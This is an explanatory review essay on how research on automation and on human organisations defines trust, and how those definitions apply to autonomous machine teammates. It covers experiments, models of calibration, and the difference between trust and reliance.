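# Trust in Autonomy and Trust in Autonomous Teammates: Defining Two Constructs in Human-Autonomy Teaming Research

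## Why researchers are asking for a definition

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people who work in teams with machines that make some of their own decisions. The field grew out of about forty years of research on how operators use automation, and it borrows heavily from the psychology of human teams. Trust is one of the things its researchers measure most often, because people can miss out on a capable machine's help if they trust it too little, or make mistakes by trusting a poor one too much. Researchers need a definition of trust before they can measure it, and many in this field have taken theirs from research on either automation or human teams.

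A 2019 drone experiment shows how the borrowing works. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues) reported on 22 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had two volunteers, a navigator and a photographer, and a pilot they knew only through text chat. The volunteers believed the pilot was a computer program, but a trained experimenter typed its messages using a restricted vocabulary, a method called the Wizard of Oz technique. Over ten missions, the experimenters made displays fail, had the pilot misunderstand messages and, in the last mission, staged a cyberattack that sent the drone towards enemy territory while the pilot denied it. The volunteers filled in a 25-question trust questionnaire after the fourth and tenth missions. Their trust in the pilot fell between the two, and the worst-performing teams trusted it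 least.

The researchers had adapted that questionnaire from work on trust between people in organisations. Their definition of trust, as confidence in someone's words, actions and decisions and willingness to act on them, also came from research on people. Integrity is a standard reason to trust a colleague, but the researchers had to reinterpret it for the machine as a policy, meaning an enforceable rule about what the program may do. It is hard to know whether a navigator who rates the pilot's integrity has anything like that in mind.

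### Automation, autonomy and the human-autonomy team

Automation is a machine that carries out a defined task in conditions that its designer or operator fixed beforehand. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, stress that these conditions are set in advance. Automation can still be sophisticated, and it can even react to the person using it. "Adaptive" automation, for example, may take over a task when sensors detect that the operator's workload has passed a threshold, but someone chose the threshold and the response in advance. The machine has no authority to decide where or when it operates. Automation tends to work badly outside the conditions its designers planned for, a weakness that engineers call brittleness.

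Autonomy is a machine's capacity and authority to choose its own actions in situations that nobody specified in advance. The same word also names a machine that has this capacity, so "the autonomy" in a paper may be a drone or a piece of software. McNeese and colleagues also use the word this way, but note that people have long argued over applying it to any machine, however limited. "Trust in autonomy" therefore usually means trust in such a machine, though it could just as well mean being comfortable letting the machine decide for itself.

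Thomas O'Neill, Nathan McNeese and colleagues considered the difference between automation and autonomy in a review for the journal *Human Factors*, published online in 2020 and in print in 2022. They think the difference is a matter of degree and that the boundary moves as technology changes. But they needed a line to decide which experiments to include, so they drew one on a ten-level scale that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had published in 2000.

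| Level | What the machine does | Label in O'Neill and colleagues' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does the task | Manual control |
| 2–4 | Offers options, narrows them down or suggests one | No autonomy (automation as a tool) |
| 5 | Proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves | Partial autonomy |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Partial autonomy |
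| 7–10 | Acts on its own; at level 7 it informs the human, at level 10 it ignores the human | High autonomy |

The scale ranks machines by how much they decide without human approval. It doesn't measure how well a machine copes with the unforeseen, which is the property Lyons and colleagues care about, and a machine can have one property without the other. An automatic emergency brake ranks high on the scale because it acts without the driver's approval, yet its designers decided in advance when it would activate. A planning program might handle a situation nobody had foreseen and still need a human's approval at every step. Anyone who studies trust in autonomy has to say which property they mean, or require both.

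Lyons and colleagues also think that people experience automation and autonomy as different in kind. In their example, a fighter pilot treats the autopilot as part of the plane's controls and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in an elevator. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but with the drone, the pilot has to give up control to a partner and believe that it will help when needed. The example is hypothetical and has no data behind it. Lyons and colleagues also grant that, since all machines run on algorithms, the distinction between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". The two claims are consistent if the difference in kind lies in how people treat the machine, regardless of how it works inside.

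The last basic term is the human-autonomy team. O'Neill and colleagues define it as one or more people and one or more autonomous agents who depend on each other in their activities and outcomes and pursue a common goal, where each member has a distinct role and the others recognise it as a member. The same researchers define an autonomous agent as a computer-based entity that people recognise as having such a role. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of the terms in use, treats the human-autonomy team as central to the field.

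Under the recognition clause, two crews could work with the same software in the same way, yet only the crew that thought of it as a member would be a human-autonomy team. The clause may also exclude much real work, because people tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a May 2026 review. McNeese and colleagues are stricter in one respect, since they expect the members to interact as peers, with no supervisor among them. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, require neither condition. They define a team as at least one human and one AI agent with separate roles, some interdependence and a shared goal. This looser definition suits the study of trust better because it defines the teammate without reference to the human's attitude toward it. Under this definition,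 an autonomous teammate is an autonomous agent that holds a role in such a team, as distinct from a tool that one person uses.

O'Neill and colleagues found 76 articles that met their criteria. Every study took place in a simulation, 57 of them in military or emergency settings, and in 45 the team was one person and one agent. The reviewers excluded physical robots because a body might change how people feel about a machine. Trust, performance and workload were among the most common outcomes. Researchers had measured coordination in so many ways that the reviewers doubted whether the results were comparable. Psychologists speak of a "jingle fallacy" when one name covers different things, and the reviewers saw much the same pattern for trust.

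### The parts of a trust relation

Definitions of trust differ, but nearly all of them share a few parts, which Tielman and colleagues set out. These include a trustor, who trusts, and a trustee, whom the trustor trusts. In the drone experiment, the navigator was a trustor and the supposed computer pilot was a trustee. A trustee can also be a whole team or an institution.

Trust requires the trustor to have something at risk. If the pilot flies off course, the navigator's mission fails. Laboratory researchers usually cannot put people in real danger, so they use lost points or penalties instead, and it is unclear how much trust a few points can elicit. Trust also requires uncertainty. A navigator who knew exactly what the pilot would do next could act on that knowledge without needing to trust the pilot.

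Most researchers treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, the act of depending on the trustee. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. The navigator may have little trust in the pilot and still depend on it because nobody else can fly the drone. Someone with great confidence in their own skill may leave a machine switched off even though they trust it fully. The trust chapter of the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a subtler case, in which a person can have good reason to hand a task to a machine that does it worse than they would, because that frees their attention for something more important. An observer who counted how often people used the machine would mistakenly record high trust. Tielman and colleagues therefore advise against the common practice of defining trust as an attitude and then measuring only behaviour.

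Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the trustee that make trust warranted, and perceived trustworthiness is the trustor's estimate of those qualities. Calibration is how closely the estimate matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness. People who overestimate a machine use it for jobs it cannot do, while people who underestimate it leave a useful machine idle.

Tielman and colleagues regard trustworthiness as more than an objective property of the agent. Engineers can test a machine's accuracy and robustness against a specification, but trustworthiness usually also includes benevolence, the trustee's good will towards the trustor, which depends on who the trustor is. A system that serves a manager's interests may not serve those of the worker beside it. The researchers also distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. Someone who has never worked with an agent may have no view of it,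 whereas someone who distrusts it expects that it may act against their interests.

Even people who accept all these parts can disagree about which of them is trust. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* lists several older definitions. The psychologist Julian Rotter defined trust as an expectancy that one can rely on another's word or promise. Roger Mayer and colleagues, whose model dominates research on trust at work, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. A navigator might fully expect the pilot to keep to the route but refuse to depend on it, perhaps out of caution about machines in general. This navigator trusts the pilot by Rotter's definition but not by Mayer's, so two researchers using different definitions could test the same person and publish opposite results.

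### What the critics want

Calls for better definitions come from several directions, and they do not all ask for the same thing.

Some critics want researchers to agree on a definition of trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) comes from a neighbouring field, research on programmers who use AI, but its criticism also applies to human-autonomy teaming. It reports that software engineering articles rarely define trust, and it objects to equating trust with accepting an assistant's output. It argues that researchers cannot properly combine the results of separate studies without a common definition. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available measures, describes approaches to trust research as being as varied as the products meant to inspire trust.

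*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the separate concern that existing trust surveys, which researchers developed for interactions with other people or with automation, may miss what is specific to human-autonomy teams. If they do, agreeing on one old definition would not solve the problem, because researchers could all use the same questionnaire and still miss it.

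The National Academies committee, which wrote with military operations in mind, had two complaints. One is that researchers have paid too little attention to the organisational and social factors around AI systems, including how people adapt, negotiate and align their goals. Most experiments assume that team members share a goal, but in a fast-changing operation a unit's immediate task may conflict with the wider strategy. An AI system that draws on more information than the soldier beside it may then act in a way that makes no sense to the soldier. The soldier may come to distrust it even though it performs well, and a study that varied only the machine's reliability could not explain why.

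The committee's other complaint is that a strict definition limits research to what makes people rely on a machine or comply with it (do what it advises) when something is at risk. The committee wants researchers to treat trust as a process that develops over many encounters and affects broader outcomes such as cooperation. It distinguishes cooperation from coordination, which is the timing and arrangement of joint decisions. Cooperation arises when members' own goals differ from the joint one, and it shows most clearly when a member gives up a benefit of its own for the team. Psychologists call such an occasion a strain test, and trust grows when a teammate passes by helping at some cost to itself. It is hard to picture an autopilot in a strain test, and it is unclear what would count as a cost to an autonomous agent, although the committee's examples are time and other resources, which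 a machine can at least run short of.

The chapter opens with the standard definition from automation research, in which John Lee and Katrina See described trust in 2004 as an attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The committee does not reject this definition, but it objects to how narrowly researchers have applied it. The committee also says that much of its argument rests on its own judgment.

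Part of the case for a definition rests on experiments. Several studies have found that well-calibrated trust is not enough to make a human and a machine perform better together. It makes no difference when the two do well and badly on the same cases, because a person who rightly doubts the machine would have made the same mistake. Other studies have found that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust scores tend to split into two clusters, and differences in their general readiness to trust do not explain the split well. The National Academies committee takes this, along with other evidence, as a reason to measure distrust separately instead of treating it as the bottom end of the trust scale. If the committee is right, researchers have already been measuring at least two things on a single scale.

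The three MULTITTRUST workshops, held in 2023 and 2024, took a different approach. They brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and others. The organisers wanted people from each discipline to understand what the others meant, rather than to agree on a single definition. Tielman and colleagues report five concepts as the outcome: trust, trustworthiness, trust calibration, artificial trust (a machine's internal estimate of whether to rely on another party) and team trust (trust as a property of a whole team). Their account is based on notes from the discussion groups, so it covers where the participants agreed rather than the views of the whole field.

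Researchers have agreed on most of the parts of a trust relation, and that human trust in AI should match what the AI can do. But some hold that only humans can trust, which would make "artificial trust" a misleading name. It is also unclear whether trust in a team with machine members should follow the model of human teams or is something completely new, and whether a person's trust in an AI agent can be separated from their trust in the company that built it or the manager who brought it into the team. For example, a navigator who marks "I trust the pilot" about an AI pilot may be thinking of its programmers.

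Tielman and colleagues come close to proposing two kinds of trust, one for tools and one for teammates. They suggest that trust may depend on performance alone if a researcher uses a language model only to summarise a paper, but that "deeper trust may be required" if the model becomes a partner in brainstorming hypotheses. They offer this as advice for designing experiments and give no data showing that the deeper kind exists. Someone who favours a single definition could reply that the researcher has the same attitude in both cases but more at stake when brainstorming.

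Tielman and colleagues also defend the large number of trust questionnaires, which other critics see as a symptom of disorder. Most questionnaires ask whether the trustee is capable, honest and so on, and what makes a party trustworthy varies with the setting. A surgical robot and a logistics program, for example, fail people in different ways. This defense can be reconciled with the call for a common definition, because questionnaires can differ between settings and remain comparable if each researcher states what trust is and which grounds for it the questions cover. *On the Need to Rethink Trust* describes the problems that arise when researchers don't state these things.

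Another complaint is that many studies pair a human with an artificial agent but examine only the human's trust in the machine. Tielman and colleagues include among these a 2025 literature review by Wen Duan and colleagues, *Trusting Autonomous Teammates in Human-AI Teams*, from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In human teams, trust goes both ways, and a navigator's trust in the pilot may depend partly on whether the pilot seems to trust the navigator. Researchers haven't settled whether anything similar holds for machines. If it does, a person's trust in a machine teammate may depend partly on whether the machine seems to trust them, which is not a factor in trusting a tool.

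Defenders of the old definitions can argue that trust in autonomous machines is the same attitude directed at new objects, and that researchers only need to measure it better. On another view there are two kinds of trust. Trust in autonomy concerns letting a machine choose actions that nobody has specified, while trust in an autonomous teammate concerns depending on it to do its part for a shared goal. A construct, in psychology, is an unobservable quantity inferred from answers or behaviour. Before psychologists accept two constructs in place of one, they look for discriminant validity, which is evidence that two measures are picking up different things. Distrust or the trust of a whole team might be further constructs. The number of constructs that researchers are calling trust when people work with autonomous machines is therefore an empirical question as well as a conceptual one.

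## Trust in automation and where its definition stops

The standard definition in automation research comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See wanted to explain why people depend on machines they should doubt and switch off machines that would help them.

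Lee and See chose the word "attitude" because earlier writers had disagreed about whether trust was a belief, an intention or an act. To separate these, they borrowed a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator might believe that a pump controller has worked well all week, feel comfortable leaving the pump to it, and intend to switch it on, but then lose the time she needed to an alarm elsewhere. She trusts the controller even though she never switched it on. Lee and See think the feeling matters in its own right, because it guides people when no rule applies and they have no time to calculate.

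An "agent" can be automation or another person, as long as it acts on the trustor's behalf and affects something the trustor wants. For example, a person with no stake in a plane doesn't need to trust its autopilot.

The uncertainty arises because the machine may be too complicated for its operator to understand fully, or because the situation may call for a response that no procedure covers. Lee and See expect trust to matter less in a stable workplace with a rule for everything. The trustor is vulnerable because she has handed over a job that could go wrong.

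### Muir's starting point

The engineer Thomas Sheridan had suggested in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation, much as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir turned the suggestion into a theory and a series of experiments in the 1980s and 1990s. Her 1994 definition, which *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reproduces, adapts one by the sociologist Bernard Barber. For Muir, trust is an expectation that one member of a system holds about another, and it has three parts:

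Trust = expected persistence + expected competence + expected fiduciary responsibility

Persistence means that the natural and moral order will continue. Competence means that the other member will do its job with technical skill. Fiduciary responsibility was Barber's term for a duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Muir also specified that trust need not match objective measures of these qualities, so people can trust too much or too little.

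Muir knew that a plain sum of the expectations was probably too simple, since it lets great competence make up for a complete lack of responsibility. She therefore proposed an equation that weights each expectation and adds terms that multiply the expectations together, though its parts are difficult to measure. In that version, competence might count for little unless the operator also expects the machine to act responsibly.

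Muir also expected operators' trust in machines to grow in the same stages as trust within couples. Research on couples had found that people first judge whether a partner is predictable, then whether the partner is dependable, and finally come to have faith in them. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe the first stage as building an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand the system and predict its behaviour.

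The experiments did not support this. In two of them, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Neville Moray had people supervise a simulated industrial process. Operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, but faith came first and predictability last, the reverse of what Muir had predicted. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, but found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

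Lee and See had already suggested that trust has no fixed order of stages and grows from whatever information is available. Muir and Moray's operators read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything, so their trust began with the only evidence they had. People in temporary groups likewise have to trust each other before they have any shared history.

### Three bases and three layers

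Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases that Lee and Moray identified in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been so far. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built, and whether the operator is using it as the designer intended. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the usual grounds for trusting a colleague. Muir's three expectations also fit these bases, with competence under performance, persistence under process and fiduciary responsibility under purpose. Fiduciary responsibility becomes much narrower when applied to machines, though. Barber meant that a person puts your interests above their own, whereas a machine meets Lee and See's version if you use it for the job it was made for.

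Some evidence suggests that operators distinguish the bases. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant and rate their trust on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in the plant's output affected the performance ratings most, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most. Operators can also reason from one basis to another, for instance by guessing from a machine's purpose how it will perform. Trust tends to be sturdy when it rests on several bases but can collapse quickly when it rests on one.

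Hoff and Bashir asked why trust in automation varies from person to person and from day to day. They reviewed 127 experiments from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the sources of variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is the trust a person brings to any machine because of personality, culture and existing beliefs. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as bad weather, a heavy workload or the operator's mood. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. For example, operators lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one.

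The bases are kinds of evidence for trusting a machine, and the layers are sources of differences in trust. An operator's learned trust can rest on any of the three bases. So although Hoff and Bashir describe three kinds of trust, their model is no reason to think psychologists need three constructs.

A trusting disposition isn't the same as gullibility. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though they say the idea needs more research.

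### Calibration

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Points below the diagonal represent under-trust, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call this "distrust", but other researchers use that word for a separate expectation of harm, so "under-trust" is clearer.

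In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as rejecting automation that works. Both terms describe behaviour. Over-trust can lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but a person can over-trust a machine without ever using it.

Lee and See add resolution and specificity because trust needs to do more than match capability on average. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. An operator whose trust hardly changes between a poor aid and an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity has two forms. With high functional specificity, the operator trusts or doubts particular parts of a system. Operators in the pasteurization studies showed this when a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. With high temporal specificity, trust keeps up with moment-to-moment changes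 in the machine.

Trust usually lags. Lee and Moray found that an operator's trust on one trial depended on their trust on the trial before, as well as on recent performance and faults. Ji Gao and Lee later wrote a simpler version:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + random noise

Here T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, and s sets how fast trust moves towards that belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aid's accuracy drops suddenly from 90% to 50% and the operator notices at once. If s is 0.2 and there is no noise, her trust falls from 0.90 to 0.82, then to about 0.76 and about 0.70. She over-trusts the aid for some time even though her beliefs are accurate, because her attitude changes more slowly than her beliefs.

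The graph also hides the practical problem that trust and capability are measured in different units. Participants in the pasteurization plant rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials. It isn't obvious whether someone who answers 7 about a controller that works 90% of the time trusts it too little. Researchers can tell from such ratings whether trust rose when the machine improved, but they need a common scale to tell whether the level of trust was correct.

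### Why trust and reliance separate

Even perfectly calibrated trust doesn't determine whether a person will use a machine. For example, an airport operator classifies bags as safe or suspect with the help of an automated aid. The aid is right 90% of the time, and she correctly believes this. If her belief is the measure of her trust, her trust is perfectly calibrated. But she also knows that she is right 95% of the time herself. Out of 1,000 bags, the aid would misjudge 100 and she would misjudge 50, so she ignores the aid.

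She might think of using it as a second opinion. If her mistakes and the aid's are independent, the 1,000 bags divide up like this:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 855 | 95 |
| Operator wrong | 45 | 5 |

They disagree about 140 bags, and she is right about 95 (68%) of them. Unless she has another clue about who is mistaken, or can check the bag again, she should go with her own judgment every time. An observer who saw her always overrule the aid when they disagreed might conclude that she distrusts it. If she gets tired and realises that her accuracy has fallen to 85%, she should start to follow the aid, although her trust in it hasn't changed.

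The example also works in the other direction. Suppose the aid is right only 70% of the time, but she believes it is right 94% of the time. She over-trusts it badly, but she still doesn't use it, so nobody notices until she is tired and relies on it.

Lee and Moray found that operators weigh trust against self-confidence. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments on the simulated pasteurization plant, where operators could run three controllers automatically or by hand. They tended to take manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and to leave the controllers on automatic when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards one mode accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of the controllers. Gao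 and Lee later expressed the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. The baggage screener's preference is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, so she works by hand.

Self-confidence can be miscalibrated too. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed as well as they did. A researcher who saw them refuse the automation might try to raise their trust in it, when the problem was at least partly their self-confidence.

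Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlation between trust and dependence across people and found that it was quite low on average. People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. This is consistent with Lee's much stronger result, because Lee followed the same operators over time and accounted for their self-confidence and biases, which comparing trust between people does not do.

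Many studies use behaviour as a stand-in for trust, usually reliance or compliance. In a warning system, a person relies on an alarm by carrying on as normal while it is silent, and complies with it by acting when it sounds. Someone who has heard many false alarms may stop complying but still take silence to mean that all is well. Measuring only one of these behaviours would give a misleading picture of their trust.

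Lyons and colleagues mention an experiment in which a planning system proposed changing the route of an unmanned aircraft. When participants could see the reasons for the change, their compliance doubled, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Perhaps they no longer needed to trust the planner because they could judge the reasons for themselves. A researcher who measured only compliance would have reported a large gain in trust.

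Reliance also affects trust. An operator cannot watch a pump controller work while she is running the pump by hand, so she may never find out that it has improved. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with very different ones, because one switches the controller on and sees it succeed while the other never tries it. So when trust and reliance rise together, it is hard to tell which rose first.

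### A machine that chooses its own actions

Lee and See wrote their definition of trust for automation, which they said does not show "intentionality or truly autonomous behavior". That leaves open how well the definition applies to a machine that chooses its own actions.

Suppose the drone team's pilot really is autonomous. The navigator has planned a route and wants to finish it on time, but the pilot decides to leave the route to give the photographer a second chance at a blurred target. This helps the team and delays the navigator's plan. If the navigator expected the pilot to do such things and was happy to fly with it, she seems to trust it as a teammate. Yet the definition of trust in automation refers to an individual's goals, and she did not expect the pilot to serve her own.

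The navigator has often adopted the team's goal as her own, but then the definition gives different results depending on which of her goals a researcher asks about. Lee and See recognized part of this gap when they noted that nobody had yet studied how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation. They added that people in such groups would also need "meta trust", their term for trust that a colleague's own trust in the machine is appropriate.

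The definition also covers only the person's trust in the machine. Lee and See point out that between people, each party knows the other is forming a view of them, and this changes how they behave. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the difference in 2000. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they thought was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand over control to the supposed human, but this belief made no difference when they knew the partner was a machine. Participants' trust in their partner was also more closely related to their decision to delegate when the partner was automatic. Lewandowsky's team suggested that people feel responsible for the outcome when they work with automation,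 but share the responsibility when they work with a person.

The experiment also gives some support to the view that trust is the same attitude in both cases. Trust developed in much the same way towards both partners and dropped quickly whenever the pump performed badly, but people acted on it differently. The results don't show how people would treat a machine that actually kept track of their reliability. Lee has since worked with Erin Chiou on a more two-way account of trust.

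Purpose is harder to carry over from automation to autonomous teammates. In Lee and See's account, automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so an operator can ask what it is for and whether she is using it that way. This works for a pump controller, but a navigator learns much less by asking it about an autonomous pilot, whose designers may have wanted it to "support the mission" without deciding whether a second photograph is worth the fuel. The pilot has to decide that in flight, so the navigator needs to know what it will prioritize when its instructions don't cover the situation, and the designers' purpose only narrows down the answer.

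The other two bases also weaken, because a good record is poor evidence about situations unlike any in it, and an understanding of the algorithm may go out of date if the machine learns. Muir's first stage of trust, in which the operator learns to predict the machine, might never be complete. The bases are still useful, since we judge human colleagues on incomplete evidence too. But an operator would have to rely more on a general view of the machine's character or priorities, and Lee and See say little about how to form one except that people may attribute motives to sophisticated machines.

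Research on trust in automation also tends to treat reliance as something trust should explain. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the three bases and three layers to a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. They reviewed about 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 and asked three engineers and two test pilots to estimate how much they had trusted the system at each point. They also used a threshold, the level of trust needed to leave the system in control. When the threshold rose above the pilot's trust, the pilot took over.

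Some takeovers had little to do with doubts about the machine's ability. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the system accelerated and braked too gently for their liking, which the researchers recorded as impatience raising the threshold. In other tests, the aircraft had to make rollercoaster-like movements so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves, although they knew the system had finer control. This looks more like a shortfall in trust, since their feelings did not match what they knew. It fits Lee and See's claim that trust is an attitude and not just a belief.

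But the study can't separate trust from reliance very well. The five participants estimated trust afterwards, partly from when the pilots had switched the system off, which is behaviour that trust was meant to explain. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company that made the system, acknowledge that the flights weren't designed to study trust.

The 2004 definition can be defended against much of this criticism. It uses the word "agent", which Lee and See applied to people as well as automation from the start, and it does not require the agent to follow a fixed procedure. Lee and See thought trust mattered most where a machine was too complex to understand and the situation called for adaptation, which describes autonomy rather well. A definition of one party's trust in another doesn't have to mention reciprocal trust, and the standard definition of trust between colleagues doesn't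 mention it either. Lee and See also warned against confusing trust with reliance, so researchers who confused the two were ignoring the definition.

Others' use of the definition supports this reply. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* first applies it to machine teammates, but then covers only a single operator supervising automation and sets aside human-autonomy teams as a different case. The National Academies committee's objection also concerned how researchers had applied the definition.

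The reply is weaker on two points. First, Lee and See's agent acts "on behalf of the person", whereas the autonomous pilot that turned back for the photograph was acting on behalf of the team. Dropping that phrase would change what Lee and See meant. Second, a definition broad enough to cover a pump controller, an autonomous pilot and a human colleague gives researchers no way to say how trust in one differs from trust in another. This is not a problem for someone who thinks trust is a single attitude, but anyone who thinks a teammate calls for a different kind of trust will have to look for the difference in people's grounds for trusting. The most developed account of those grounds comes from research on human colleagues.

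## Trust between human colleagues and what carries over to machines

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. The trustor must expect the other party to do a particular thing that matters to her, and her willingness must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". For example, a supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account, and doesn't keep checking on him, will suffer if he handles it badly.

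Mayer and colleagues wanted to separate trust from its causes and effects, which earlier writers had mixed up. The supervisor's belief that the employee is good at his job is a cause of her willingness, and handing over the account is an effect of it. In the sequence of beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour that Lee and See later borrowed, willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude, which is how Lee and See define trust. The standard definitions of trust in colleagues and trust in automation therefore describe slightly different states of mind, apart from any difference between trusting a person and trusting a machine.

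The definition also applies only to an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting and reacting "with volition", meaning by its own will. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he doesn't trust the weather in this sense, because he isn't making himself vulnerable to another party. A pump controller is identifiable, but few operators would think it has a will. An autonomous pilot that turns back for a second photograph is a harder case. The condition concerns what the trustor perceives, so a navigator who sees the pilot as acting by its own will can trust it under this definition, even if she is wrong.

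In the model, trust depends on how the trustor sees three qualities in the trustee. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a manager might trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost has no integrity in the eyes of a trustor who rejects that principle.

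Mayer and colleagues illustrate how the qualities work together with the example of an employee and a possible mentor. A well-meaning mentor with little ability may not know whom to tell about the employee's mistakes, and could damage her career. A skilled and honest mentor who feels no attachment to her may use the same information to benefit the company at her expense. The outcome is less clear when a manager treats other people badly but goes out of his way to help one employee. She has good evidence of his goodwill, but may wonder when he will turn on her too. Whether she trusts him will depend partly on her propensity to trust, her general readiness to trust people.

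Being willing to take a risk exposes the trustor to no risk until she acts. She compares her trust with the risk she sees in the situation and goes ahead if her trust is greater, much as the test pilots left the aeroplane in control while their trust stayed above a threshold. The outcome then changes her view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when she can ask others about the trustee's reputation, and benevolence to matter more once she has seen how the trustee treats her.

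### Trust based on evidence and trust based on care

*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) defines trust as confidence in what a colleague says, does and decides, together with a willingness to act on it. A similar definition was later used in the 2019 drone experiment. McAllister distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that a colleague is competent and reliable, from affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond between people who care about each other's welfare and believe that the feeling is mutual.

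McAllister tested the division between cognition-based and affect-based trust on 194 managers and professionals, who answered questions about colleagues from other departments. Six statements measured cognition-based trust, such as whether they could rely on the colleague not to cause extra work through carelessness. Five measured affect-based trust, such as whether both people would feel a loss if one of them was transferred. The two scores correlated at 0.63, so people who gave a colleague a high score on one usually gave a high score on the other. But a statistical model with two forms of trust fitted the answers significantly better than one that merged them. Managers also reported higher affect-based trust, but not higher cognition-based trust, in colleagues who took a personal interest in them.

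Cognition-based trust had no clear relation to how reliably the colleagues said they did their jobs. McAllister also could not separate it statistically from the absence of monitoring and defensive behaviour, such as keeping a backup plan in case the colleague let the manager down. The questionnaire therefore did not clearly distinguish trusting someone from acting as if one does, a distinction that Mayer and colleagues drew in the same year.

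Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, questioned the division. They combined the results of 184 studies and asked experts to judge what five common trust questionnaires covered. They also cited an earlier analysis of trust in human teams, in which the two forms had a correlation of 0.76. Their main objection is that "affect-based" trust has little to do with emotions or moods. The questions used to measure it are mostly about what someone believes about a relationship, such as whether a colleague would respond kindly to hearing about a problem. Legood and colleagues prefer to treat trust as a single willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues did, but with a wider range of grounds.

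*Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, published in 2024, compared people's willingness to rely on a colleague with their willingness to tell the colleague something sensitive. Strong evidence of competence could mostly make up for a weak bond for relying on a colleague, but not for disclosing information. If this holds for machines, a human navigator may not need a bond with an autonomous pilot to follow its route, but might need one before telling it that she misread the map.

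### What each element could mean for a machine

Ability carries over most easily, because engineers can test whether a drone pilot holds its course without knowing anything about its motives. The habit of guessing one ability from another may not carry over. Someone who can land a plane in a crosswind can almost certainly read a weather report, but a landing program may not be able to. Mayer and colleagues warned that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?", and specifying the task matters even more with a machine.

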